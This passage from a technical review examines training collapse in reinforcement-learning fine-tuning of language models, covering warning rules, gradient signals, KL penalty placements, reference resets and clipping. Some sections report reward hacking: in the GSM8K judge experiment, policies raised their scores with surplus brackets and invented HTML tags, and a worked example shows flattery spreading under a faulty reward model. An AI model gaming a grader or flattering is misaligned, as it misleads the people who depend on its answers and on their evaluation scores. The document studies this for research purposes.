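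GRPO made the extra rewards decisive. When every attempt in a group fails, these rewards are among the few remaining differences between attempts, and GRPO magnifies them by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts earns an extra 0.1 and the others earn nothing, its advantage is 1.73, the same as if it had earned 1. Wang's software pooled all the steps of a group, up to 200 values, and advantages reached 5 to 9. Cutting the extra reward to a tenth of its size did not reduce these advantages. The agents learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. By the end, they predicted every observation correctly, used all 50 steps and completed no tasks.

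Wang's rule raises an alarm once a run has met three conditions:

- entropy has declined
- the agent's predictions are at least 95% accurate
- episodes last at least 95% of the limit, or 47.5 steps out of 50

Wang set the rule's thresholds using four collapsed runs, then applied the rule once to fourteen other runs. Three of these collapsed, and the rule flagged them 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance. It also raised one false alarm among the eleven healthy runs.

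The lead times are measured to the point where success fell to 6.5% or less and stayed there, but performance starts to decline well before that. In the main run of the 4-billion-parameter model, the decline began around step 45 and success reached zero at step 85. None of the changes Wang tried after a collapse restored the policy, including removing the division by the standard deviation. An alarm 13 steps ahead may therefore come too late to save the run, although it would still save the compute needed to continue.

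Entropy alone would have been an unreliable warning signal. In one healthy run, it dipped to 0.095 while the agent was succeeding. In another, it fell to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. Verma treats a steady slide from about 0.4 to below 0.05 as a sign of impending collapse, but stopping training at that limit would have ended the second run just before it improved. Entropy also rose back to between 0.39 and 0.52 after the collapses, so a normal reading does not show that a policy is healthy.

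The rule covers a narrow class of failures. Most agents do not predict their own observations, so the rule would need a substitute for its prediction condition to work on them. Two runs of the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed when Wang trained the predictions through a supervised loss instead of a reward. Wang excludes them because this kind of collapse bypasses the length condition, but the rule would not have warned their operator. Wang also did not score five further collapses that came after the evaluation date.

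#### What one alarm is worth

The share of alarms that are true depends on how common collapse is. Suppose one run in ten collapses, and the rule catches every collapse but also flags one healthy run in eleven. Of 110 runs, 11 would collapse and set off true alarms, and 9 of the 99 healthy runs would set off false ones. So 11 of the 20 alarms, or 55%, would be true. That share would be 92% if half of all runs collapsed and 10% if one in a hundred did.

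With only three collapses and eleven healthy runs, the rule's detection and false-alarm rates are very uncertain. A rule that catches only half of all collapses would still catch all three one time in eight, and a rule that misfires on 36% of healthy runs would have about a 5% chance of misfiring on no more than one of eleven. The result is still better than chance, since four alarms placed at random on the fourteen runs would include all three collapses only 1.1% of the time. The test is therefore fair evidence that the rule works on runs of this kind, but it provides little evidence about how accurate the rule is.

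The number of false alarms is debatable. The flagged run later scored 38.6% in a larger evaluation, compared with an average of 44.1% for ordinary runs, so the alarm may have detected a real weakness. But the rule was based partly on two of the eleven healthy runs. Excluding them raises the false alarm rate to one in nine and lowers the share of true alarms in the example to 50%.

### The gradient of the output layer

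Developers often use each batch of rollouts for a single gradient step, because reusing it tends to make training collapse. In *When to Stop Reusing*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign that a batch should no longer be reused. They trained six Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and three kinds of agent task, and measured how much each layer's weights changed over every 10 steps. When performance began to fall, the changes surged in the output layer, the matrix that turns the network's internal state into logits, but stayed steady in the layers before it.

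The reason lies in how the error travels backwards through the network. For one sampled token, the error in the logits, E, is r × A times the derivative of the token's log-probability with respect to each logit. The output layer's gradient is E multiplied by the layer's input. An earlier layer receives E only after multiplication by another matrix, which records how strongly the logits respond to that layer. In the models Miao and colleagues measured, this response is weak. They prove that

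(earlier layer's gradient norm)² / (output layer's gradient norm)² ≤ C / (1 − p)²

where p is the sampled token's probability and C depends on the architecture. Its median was below 0.1 in every model they measured. With C at 0.1 and a token probability of 0.01, an earlier layer's gradient is less than a third as long as the output layer's. At a probability of 0.9 the limit is useless, because it allows the earlier gradient to be three times as long. But the tokens that do the damage are mostly rare ones with inflated importance ratios, and for them the limit is tight.

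The comparison covers one earlier matrix at a time, but a network has hundreds, and their combined gradients can be larger than the output layer's. This may explain why the overall gradient norm showed no clear spike when Miao and colleagues compared signals on one model and one mathematics benchmark. The KL divergence from the generating policy and the share of clipped tokens showed no clear spike either. The output layer's gradient did spike, just as the collapse began.

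A second proof links the signal to policy lag:

(output layer's gradient norm)² ≤ c × (1 + χ²)

where χ² is estimated from the batch's importance ratios. If c is fixed, a large gradient implies a large shift in the policy. But c is the largest contribution any token in the batch could make at a ratio of 1, so it varies from batch to batch, and a surge could come from there. A small gradient guarantees nothing, since the contributions of different tokens can cancel.

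#### Skipping flagged updates

The test compares each change in the squared norm, Δ, with recent changes:

z = (Δ − average of recent changes) / their standard deviation

If recent changes average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, a jump of 5 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so z is 2.5. Because the test measures changes rather than levels, a slow rise does not trigger it. When z passes a threshold, the software discards the gradient before the optimiser applies it and generates a fresh batch. Otherwise it may use the same batch up to four times.

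With this safeguard, two Qwen models matched the final performance of training that used each batch once, with 34% to 50% of the rollouts and 47% to 76% of the time. The saving in rollouts was largest for the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, which needed 34% of the rollouts but 73% of the time. Without the test, training that reused every batch four times progressed quickly at first and then collapsed.

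The thresholds were 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0, which are very sensitive settings. If ordinary changes followed a bell curve, a threshold of 0.5 would flag 31% of healthy steps. The main text gives no false-alarm rate, but the rate matters little for this purpose because a false alarm only leads to a skipped update and some unused data. A 31% rate would be too high for deciding whether to abandon an expensive run.

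The spike also occurs during the collapse, not before it. The method works because it blocks the update that caused the spike. Miao and colleagues saw no spike in their runs with one update per batch, but those runs stayed healthy, so the signal remains untested on runs of this kind that collapse.

### A monitor for recursive training

When models train on their predecessors' text, their scores on real text can improve for a while before they fail. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) proposes monitoring the model's entropy on a fixed set of texts instead. In five recursive runs on TinyStories, Zhang dated the warning to the generation in which this entropy fell below half its starting value, with a measure of change in the model's internal activations as a backup. Zhang defined visible collapse as perplexity on held-out text rising above five times its lowest value and staying there. The warning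 came before collapse in all five runs, at a median of generation 4, compared with generation 6 for collapse.

Some of this lead comes from the choice of limits, because a halving is a much milder condition than a fivefold rise. Zhang's run with GPT-2 on Wikipedia text shows this.

| Generation | No intervention: entropy | No intervention: perplexity | 10% real data: entropy | 10% real data: perplexity |
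|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Without intervention, the model's entropy fell below 1.74, half its starting value, at generation 4, and its perplexity passed five times its minimum at generation 7. By Zhang's definitions, the entropy alarm came three generations early. But perplexity had already more than doubled by generation 4, so an alarm set at twice the minimum perplexity would have gone off at the same time as the entropy alarm.

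The entropy threshold of 1.74 gave a false alarm in the run with 10% real data. Entropy fell below it at generation 2, but the model recovered and ended with a lower perplexity than it started with. As Zhang says, entropy fell while perplexity was still improving. But it also fell during the early generations of a GPT-2 run that stayed healthy throughout, so an early decline does not identify the runs that will fail.

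Zhang also argues that waiting makes repair harder. In one TinyStories run, brief training with 0.5% real data brought the models from generations 2 and 4 back to perplexities of 64 and 57, but those from generations 6 and 8 only to 92 and 124. There is no sign in this run that repair got harder before generation 4.

Zhang then used the signals to control how much generated text entered each round. None of the five controlled runs collapsed, and their final perplexity averaged 11.9. When the share of generated text was held at 27%, the controller's average, no run collapsed either, and perplexity was 10.9. Reducing the share seems to have mattered more than timing the reduction. Zhang points out, however, that nobody would have known the right constant in advance.

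### Comparing detectors at equal false-alarm rates

A detector that flags every case catches every collapse, so detection rates mean little without false-alarm rates. In *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, Mullett (2026) therefore accepts a detector only if at least one of its settings flags between 3% and 7% of healthy cases. Mullett fixed this range before running the tests, which used a simulated film recommender and stock-market data from two periods of turmoil. Mullett's own detector looks for growing disturbances, persistence and falling diversity at the same time.

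| Data | Detector | Healthy cases flagged | Collapses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | autocorrelation | 5 of 38 (13%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Markets | permutation entropy | 14 of 38 (37%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Markets | Mullett's, loosest setting | 9 of 38 (24%) | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Recommender | matrix profile | 1.4% of 4,755 | 11% of 35,584 |
| Both | Mullett's, planned setting | none | none |

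No detector was acceptable on either dataset. On the market data, the first three in the table flagged healthy periods more often than collapses, so their alarms were misleading. The matrix profile, which searches for unusual stretches in a series, flagged collapses about eight times as often as healthy cases. It failed because it raised too few false alarms, which seems a poor reason to reject it, though it also missed 89% of the collapses.

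These results do not carry over to language models. Mullett's only evidence there is a set of points read off Shumailov and colleagues' published perplexity curves, with no false-alarm rate. The method would still be worth copying, and it shows how small the existing tests are. With eleven healthy runs, the two lowest false-alarm rates that could be measured for Wang's rule are 0% and 9%, so no result could have fallen in Mullett's range. One false alarm would give a rate in that range only with at least 15 healthy runs.

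### When every average looks healthy

Suppose a prompt has eight equally good answers and the base model gives each of them 12.5% of the time. A policy that always gives the same one gets full reward, and grading its answers one by one reveals no problem. Its KL divergence from the base model is log 8, or about 2.1 nats. Over a 500-token response, this averages about 0.004 nats per token, which would be easy to overlook among harmless changes in wording.

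Comparing the answers with each other immediately shows the loss of diversity. Among 16 responses, the base model gives about seven different answers on average and the policy gives one. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a similar case from a study by Pandey, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while output diversity fell 6.5-fold.

Wang found something similar when replaying a collapsed agent and a healthy one for 12 episodes each. The collapsed agent made invalid moves 0.5% of the time, compared with 17.3% for the healthy one, and its predictions were always in the right format. But it visited 1.25 locations per episode instead of 4.6 and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. Checking each action separately would have ranked the collapsed agent above the healthy one, which could do the tasks.

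GRPO already generates several responses per prompt, so counting the distinct final answers in each group takes almost no extra compute. The training prompts change from step to step, though, so a fixed set of prompts at a fixed temperature gives a cleaner curve. On a question with one correct answer, the count should fall as the model learns, and it matters more whether the model still reaches that answer by different methods. Counting methods requires a person or another model to compare the solutions.

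#### Averages that hide a few tokens

A KL curve can stay flat while the reward falls, as in the zero-mismatch study, and averages over tokens can also hide problems. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents whose loss, reward, entropy and overall KL stayed stable while some probability ratios became more extreme in text written after a tool call. The post recommends measuring the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio separately for text before and after tool calls.

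The split helps because an average over all tokens can hide a large change in a small share of them. For example, if 5% of tokens follow a tool call and their average log-ratio grows tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.2, the average over all tokens rises only from 0.02 to 0.029. In Microsoft's experiments, restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth. The experiments were small and short, and the post gives no error rates.

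Some faults do not show up in any of these numbers. Bajaj describes a bug in TRL, a widely used training library, that replaced each token's importance ratio with the average over the response. The loss fell and the policy appeared to improve even though the gradients were wrong. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification.

### A practical order of checks

Many of the limits in use are rules of thumb. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) recommends investigating when more than 30% of updates are clipped, when over 20% of responses hit the length limit, or when the average response length moves more than 30% from its starting value. The check on average length would have given ample warning in *Beyond Precision*, where length jumped nearly 200 steps before the collapse, but models also write longer answers when they learn to reason.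 The sample code also prints a warning when the logged KL exceeds 0.5, whichever trainer logged it, even though 0.5 nats is a drastic change per token and a small one per response.

In the table, "tested" means someone applied the check to runs and reported how it performed. "Custom" means practitioners recommend the check from experience.

| When | Check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | jump in the output layer's gradient | tested as an automatic guard for reused batches; no false-alarm rate |
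| Every step | entropy | tested; misfires when used alone |
| Every step | overall gradient norm, KL, share of clipped tokens | custom; no clear spike in Miao and colleagues' comparison |
| Every step | spread of rewards within groups, response length, unparseable outputs | custom |
| Every step, for agents with tools | extreme log-ratios after tool calls | shown in small experiments; no error rates |
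| Every validation | Wang's rule, for agents that predict their observations | tested on fourteen runs |
| Every validation | distinct answers to a fixed set of prompts | custom |
| Every generation of recursive training | entropy on fixed texts, alongside perplexity | tested on five runs; one clear misfire on GPT-2 |
| At regular intervals and after any alarm | reading samples | custom |

Checks that need few resources are best used to trigger those that need more. In the earlier example, 11 of 20 alarms were true. If a second check also caught every collapse and falsely flagged one healthy run in eleven, independently of the first, about 93% of the runs flagged by both would be real collapses. Real checks are less independent, because entropy, length and KL all change when a model learns something new. The spread of rewards within a group can also vanish because every answer is right.

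Reading samples takes the most time per response, but it can reveal faults that no one thought to measure, such as the explicit text produced by the reversed reward. If 5% of responses are garbled, a reader who looks at 20 random ones has a 64% chance of seeing at least one, and a reader who looks at 60 has about a 95% chance. The samples should be random, because a reader who looks only at the highest-scoring responses will miss any failure that the reward penalises.

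## Trials of penalties for leaving the base model

A KL penalty penalizes the policy at every training step for its distance from a reference model, whereas a warning signal requires someone to decide how to respond. In theory, the optimal policy under this penalty is a reweighted version of the base model, rather than one that always gives the single best-scoring answer. Developers disagree about how to compute the penalty, and some no longer use one.

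### In the reward or in the loss

One option is to subtract the penalty from the reward. For each sampled token, the software multiplies the log-ratio log p − log b by the penalty strength β, subtracts the result from the reward, and treats it as a constant during training. With β at 0.05, a correct answer worth 1 point gets a net reward of zero if its log-ratios add up to 20. Early work on learning from human preferences used this method with the k1 estimator. GRPO instead adds β × k3 to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so the software differentiates the estimate itself.

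Each method captures only part of the gradient. A change in the parameters alters the estimate k for a given text, and it also alters how often the policy writes that text. By the product rule,

∇ Σ p × k = average of ∇k + average of k × ∇ log p

An estimator in the loss supplies the first term, and one in the reward supplies the second. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out when one term is enough. In the earlier two-token example, the policy gives token A a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.5. The table compares the average gradients with respect to A's logit. The correct gradient is positive, because training moves against the gradient of a penalty and A's probability needs to fall.

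| Estimator | Place | Average gradient | Fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | reward | 0.198 (exact) | stable |
| k1 | loss | 0 | unstable |
| k3 | loss | 0.400 | stable |
| k3 | reward | −0.202 | collapse |

k1 in the loss has no effect on average, because its gradient is ∇ log p, which averages zero over the policy's own samples. It adds only noise. For the same reason, k1 in the reward is exact, since the term it leaves out is zero.

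k3 in the reward pushes the wrong way here. It is never negative, so every sampled token incurs a charge, and the largest charge falls on token B, which the policy already produces too rarely. Training then makes B rarer still. k1 gives B a negative charge, which amounts to a bonus, and so draws the policy back.

k3 in the loss has the right sign but the wrong size. Shah and colleagues show that its average gradient is that of the forward KL(base ‖ policy) for each token, in contexts that the policy wrote. The difference matters most near collapse. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.999, the exact gradient of KL(policy ‖ base) is only 0.007, while k3 in the loss gives 0.499. However, nearly all of that pull comes from token B, which appears once in 1,000 draws and then has a weight of 499. A penalty meant to steady training can therefore cause an occasional large gradient of its own.

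Using k3 in both the reward and the loss gives 0.400 − 0.202 = 0.198, the exact gradient. Using k2 in the loss is also exact for a single token, with a gradient of log(p/b) × ∇ log p, even though k2 underestimates the divergence itself in this example.

### What each placement did in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with the penalty strength β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They took one update per batch, so stale data could not explain the differences. When the k3 estimate of divergence was in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every strength. When the k1 estimate was in the loss, Llama was unstable at every strength except 0.1, and Qwen was unstable at 1. The paper's text and figure give conflicting results for Qwen at 0.1.

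At a β of 0.05, k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than k3 in the loss, the other stable placement. The relative improvement for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which it had not trained on. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the unbiased gradient. A shorter comparison supports this explanation, since k1 or k3 placed in both the reward and the loss also beat k3 in the loss alone. But the same β can give penalties of different strengths. In the two-token example, k3 in the loss gives a gradient twice as large as the exact one, and in the Qwen runs it kept the forward KL lower. Lower values of β gave higher accuracy with both placements, so part of the advantage could come from a weaker penalty. Comparing the placements at equal distance from the base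 model would separate the two explanations.

When the generator lags behind the trainer, none of the four placements gives an unbiased gradient, but the ranking stayed the same in such runs.

### Aiming for a set distance

A fixed β does not fix the distance. Ziegler and colleagues, whose reversed reward produced explicit text, found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β towards a target:

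error = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the divergence is twice the target, the error is capped at 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β takes 35 updates to double. The cap prevents one noisy estimate from changing the penalty abruptly, but it also lets a fast-moving policy overshoot the target.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward in a PPO run with an adaptive penalty, which started at a β of 0.05, began to fall partway through. The paper attributes this to the policy having moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. PPO without a penalty reached a higher reward at a much larger divergence. Both runs were scored by the same reward model they were trained against, so the higher score does not prove that the text was better.

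### Whether reasoning models need a penalty

*DAPO*, a 2025 training recipe by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, drops the penalty. According to Shah and colleagues, it does so to let the model explore more and to save the memory a reference model would use. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) says that *DAPO* and similar work argue that models naturally diverge when they learn to reason at length. If a good reasoning model has to end up far from its starting point, penalising that distance works against the training.

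NVIDIA's researchers reply that this applies mostly to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write coherent reasoning, and kept a KL penalty with β at 0.0001. They trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. A higher sampling temperature only delayed the fall in entropy. They found the KL penalty was a stronger and more stable remedy than temperature and a raised clipping limit.

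The starting model does not fully account for the results of Shah and colleagues. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which was already fine-tuned, learned to predict program inputs and outputs best without a penalty when its training data were fresh. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the same model was unstable without a penalty when the generator lagged behind the trainer. Adding a penalty, using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, stabilised it. The age of the data seems to matter more than the starting model here, although the task and β also changed. The penalty that worsened learning had a β of 0.1, which is 1,000 times NVIDIA's value, so this result provides little evidence about very weak penalties.

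The reliability of the reward matters too. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One came from a program that checked the answer and its format. The other came from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5.

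| True accuracy after training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5B model | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program, 1.5B model | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5B model | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5B model | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the program, the penalty lowered the smaller model's result by 8 percentage points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after training without a penalty, even though the smaller model's judge scores rose sharply in the same setup. The policies had learned to raise their judge scores by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The results for the larger model come from single runs, but a gap of more than 50 points is unlikely to be due to chance alone. For the smaller model under the judge, the gap is within the variation between seeds.

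#### Sparse rewards and a penalty to the rollout policy

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, reports a much stronger effect in tiny networks. A two-layer Transformer had to write a string of two kinds of symbol in a prescribed order, and earned a reward only if the entire string was right. A random string of 8 symbols is right once in 256 attempts, so at first most groups of eight responses contained no correct string.

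| Share of strings with an error | 7 symbols | 8 symbols | 9 symbols | 10 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 14.5% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 50.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 66.6% | 92.5% | above 95% | above 95% |

Kaddour concludes that the KL term is GRPO's main stabiliser under sparse reward. But the networks started from random weights, so there was no base model to stay close to. The penalty instead measured distance from the rollout policy, the snapshot that generated the current batch. It limited policy lag over several updates on one batch, much as PPO's clip is meant to do, and reset to zero with each new batch.

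Another of Kaddour's experiments suggests how the penalty helped. Groups in which all responses earn the same reward contribute nothing at the first update. Once other groups have moved the policy, the penalty on these uniform groups pulls it back towards the snapshot. When Kaddour removed the uniform groups from the loss, the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7% across 30 seeds. This is good evidence for limiting the change within a batch, but it has no bearing on drift from a base model.

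#### What developers report

Published reports differ on whether to keep the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, as examples of training without it, and a report from the Kimi team as an example of keeping it for stability. Among 2026 reports, *Ring-Zero* describes a crash after the penalty was removed, which supports keeping it. Shah and colleagues note that Prime-RL, a training library, seems to have removed its KL loss term.

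A reference model can also be used to estimate each token's advantage. At the penalised optimum, this advantage equals β times the difference between the token's log-ratio and the average log-ratio in that context. In the two-token example, A would have an advantage of 0.22 × β and B one of −1.98 × β. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, use this relation to avoid training a second network to estimate advantages. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, their method scored higher than GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. They tuned the settings specific to their method but kept the shared ones the same for both.

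### Resetting the reference

NVIDIA's researchers saw that in long training with a fixed reference, the KL term could come to dominate the loss and shrink the useful updates as the policy moved away from the reference. So from time to time, usually when validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's running averages.

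The first run ended with unstable training and falling scores. After a reset, the second run continued with the same settings, and scores rose again. Later resets often coincided with other changes, such as new data, a penalty for responses that failed to stop, or an increase from 16 to 32 responses per problem. The second run is therefore the clearest evidence that resets help, although clearing the optimiser could also explain its improvement.

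It is also unclear how so weak a penalty could dominate. When k3 is in the loss, its average gradient with respect to the logits at each position has a size of at most √2 × β, or 0.00014 with NVIDIA's setting. That could outweigh the reward only where the reward's gradient had almost vanished, or in occasional tokens to which the reference model assigns a probability thousands of times higher than the policy does. In the tool-calling run of Hao and colleagues, a penalty with the same β did not prevent collapse.

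#### Why the total drift has no fixed limit

Suppose training reaches the penalised optimum in each round, and the result then becomes the reference for the next. The first round multiplies every response's probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the total to 1. The second round does the same to the new distribution. After i rounds the policy is

p(y) ∝ b(y) × exp(i × R(y)/β)

Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is the optimum for a single fixed reference with a penalty of β/i. Ten resets weaken the penalty tenfold, and with enough resets it disappears. The earlier example with plain, good and garbled text shows the consequence for β = 1:

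| Round | Garbled text | KL from the current reference | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 57.3% | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.5 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.008 | 9.2 |

In the fourth round the penalty is almost zero because the reference now also writes garbled text. Someone who logged only the distance from the current reference would think the run was very stable. The distance from the base model stops at 9.2 nats only because garbled text had a base probability of 1 in 10,000. If the overrated text had been rarer, the policy could have drifted further. Real rounds usually stop short of the optimum, which slows the drift but doesn't limit how far it can go. Keeping a copy of the original base model makes it possible to measure the total drift even when the penalty uses a newer reference.

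#### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

If resets helped only by weakening the penalty, lowering β with a fixed reference model would work as well. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the "gold" judge, as Gao and colleagues had done. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the human-written summary 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference model and 78.1% with resets. No value of β tested with a fixed reference model matched the result with resets. Resets also helped a larger Pythia model and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but not a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them.

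They argue that resets help because long rounds let the policy settle where small parameter changes hardly affect the reward, and that reward models are more reliable there. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked, then fell once the reward had levelled off. The reward model's error on the policy's own text fell with it. On a set of general instructions, however, resets beat a fixed reference for one model size and did worse for two.

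*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) describes an older method that moves the policy instead of the reference. The method keeps a running average of the policy's weights during training. It periodically replaces the policy with this average, then restarts the average from the initial model. If each step keeps 99% of the old average and resets come every 100 steps, the initial model makes up 37% of the average at the next reset. With 1,000 steps between resets, its share would be negligible.

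The Elastic Reset paper reports higher reward with less drift on a small translation task and a film-review sentiment task, and a better technical question-answering chatbot built on LLaMA-7B. Elastic Reset repeatedly pulls the policy back towards its starting point. The name makes it easy to confuse with a reference reset, which stops measuring drift from that starting point.

### Penalising the gradient norm

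Ackermann and colleagues also tried to find flat regions directly, by subtracting a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the objective:

average reward − γ × ‖g‖²

The reasoning is that an exploited reward often has a narrow peak. For example, a particular pattern of brackets may fool a judge while a slight variation does not, so the reward changes steeply around that pattern. To estimate the gradient of the extra term, the software computes the ordinary gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how quickly the gradient changes in that direction. In one setup, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

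On GSM8K with the language-model judge, gradient regularisation without a KL penalty reached 41.0% for the smaller model and 67.8% for the larger, compared with 24.2% and 55.5% for the KL penalty. It also beat both alternatives when a program checked the answers. On general instructions, it won 59.2% of comparisons for a 3-billion-parameter model, against 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. GPT-4.1-Nano judged those comparisons and also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so the result measures agreement with one judge.

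Gradient regularisation helped even with a sound checker. On the MATH problems, an unregularised model's accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000, while its accuracy on the easiest fifth improved slightly. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest fifth rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. These differences are small and come from one model.

The theory supporting gradient regularisation assumes that actions vary continuously and that the true reward changes smoothly between similar actions. Text fits neither assumption well, since changing one digit can make an answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a wrong answer can lie in a flat region of the reward. Gradient regularisation might then favour that answer, and a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this in their experiments.

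### Sparing uncertain tokens and limiting the weights

A uniform penalty charges for a new idea at the same rate as for a grammatical slip. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weighted the charge by how certain the base model was at each position:

weight = ( (H_max − H) / H_max )^k

H is the base model's entropy there, H_max is the largest possible entropy, and k sets how sharply the weight falls as H rises. If the vocabulary has 16 symbols and the base model splits its probability equally between two of them, its entropy is a quarter of the maximum. With k at 10, the weight is then 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06. When the base model gives all its probability to one symbol, the weight is 1.

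The weighted penalty was tested on a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits and now had to add eight-digit numbers. The model failed mostly at a few "critical tokens" in its working, where it treated the number as if it were shorter. With the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right token at these positions often fell back towards its starting value. With the weighted penalty, it rose and stayed high, and the model learned the task much better. The weighted penalty is weaker only where the base model is uncertain, so the full penalty still applies where the base model is confidently wrong. Larger models on harder tasks may make more mistakes of that kind.

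Low-rank adapters restrict the weights instead of the outputs. LoRA, the common version, freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction B × A, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix with r at 16, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this limits drift enough to replace the penalty. In short GRPO runs on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, LoRA without a penalty kept its accuracy and trained faster, because no reference model had to score the text, but divergence grew with r.

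They also derive an upper bound on the KL divergence for a network with a single layer. It increases with the rank r through the factor

(2√r + √d + √k)²

where d and k are here the dimensions of the matrix. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, going from rank 1 to rank 64 raises this factor by only a third, so the bound explains little of the effect of rank. Low rank also restricts the directions in which a matrix can change, not the size of the change. A rank-one correction with large enough entries can still alter the output drastically. Rottman and colleagues call their results exploratory and say that longer runs are needed, which is where accumulated drift would matter most.

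### Fluent text that exploits a faulty reward

A KL penalty lowers the score of text that is unlikely under the reference model, regardless of whether the text is true or useful. Suppose a reward model overrates flattery by 1 point, and the base model flatters in 10% of its replies. With β at 0.2, the policy that maximises the penalised reward flatters in 94% of replies. If the reward model instead overrated garbled text by 1 point, and the base model produced such text in 1 in 10,000 replies, it would appear in only 1.5% of replies after training to the optimum. The penalty therefore keeps an error that any reader would notice rare, but allows a plausible one to become common. Raising β would reduce the flattery, but it would equally reduce good answers with the same base probability and reward advantage.

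The experiment with the language-model judge shows a milder version of this. The KL penalty kept the larger model from collapsing, but the model's accuracy was 55.5%, 17 points lower than with the same kind of penalty and a program as the checker. The judge's ordinary grading errors may account for some of the gap.

The penalty also covers only the prompts on which the software computes it, and it did not protect older skills in Luo and colleagues' runs. Developers have to include prompts that exercise those skills to preserve them, and have to correct the reward if they want to avoid flattery.

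## Trials of update limits and early stopping

A KL penalty discourages distance from a reference model but doesn't cap the size of a single update, so developers use other safeguards to limit updates. Some shrink the gradient or reduce the weight of individual tokens, and others reject a finished update or end the run.

### Clipping the gradient norm

Gradient-norm clipping rescales the gradient whenever its norm exceeds a limit c:

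clipped g = g × min( 1, c / ‖g‖ )

When the norm limit c is 1, clipping scales a gradient of (3, 4), which has a norm of 5, down to (0.6, 0.8). Both components shrink by the same factor, so the direction stays the same. Clipping adds negligible computation.

Clipping shortens a gradient but doesn't correct its direction. Suppose 99 of 100 responses each push the first parameter by 1, and one garbled response pushes the second by 300. The average gradient is (0.99, 3.00), which clipping to length 1 reduces to (0.31, 0.95). The step is shorter but still mostly follows the garbled response, and the useful part has shrunk by about two thirds.

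Clipping also does not correct a small bias that recurs at every step. The runs in *Beyond Precision* collapsed even though the software clipped every gradient with a norm above 1. The optimiser Adam divides its updates by a measure of recent gradient sizes, so halving every gradient leaves its steps almost unchanged. With Adam, clipping matters mainly when one gradient is much larger than those just before it.

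### One-sided clipping, dual clipping and a penalty on movement

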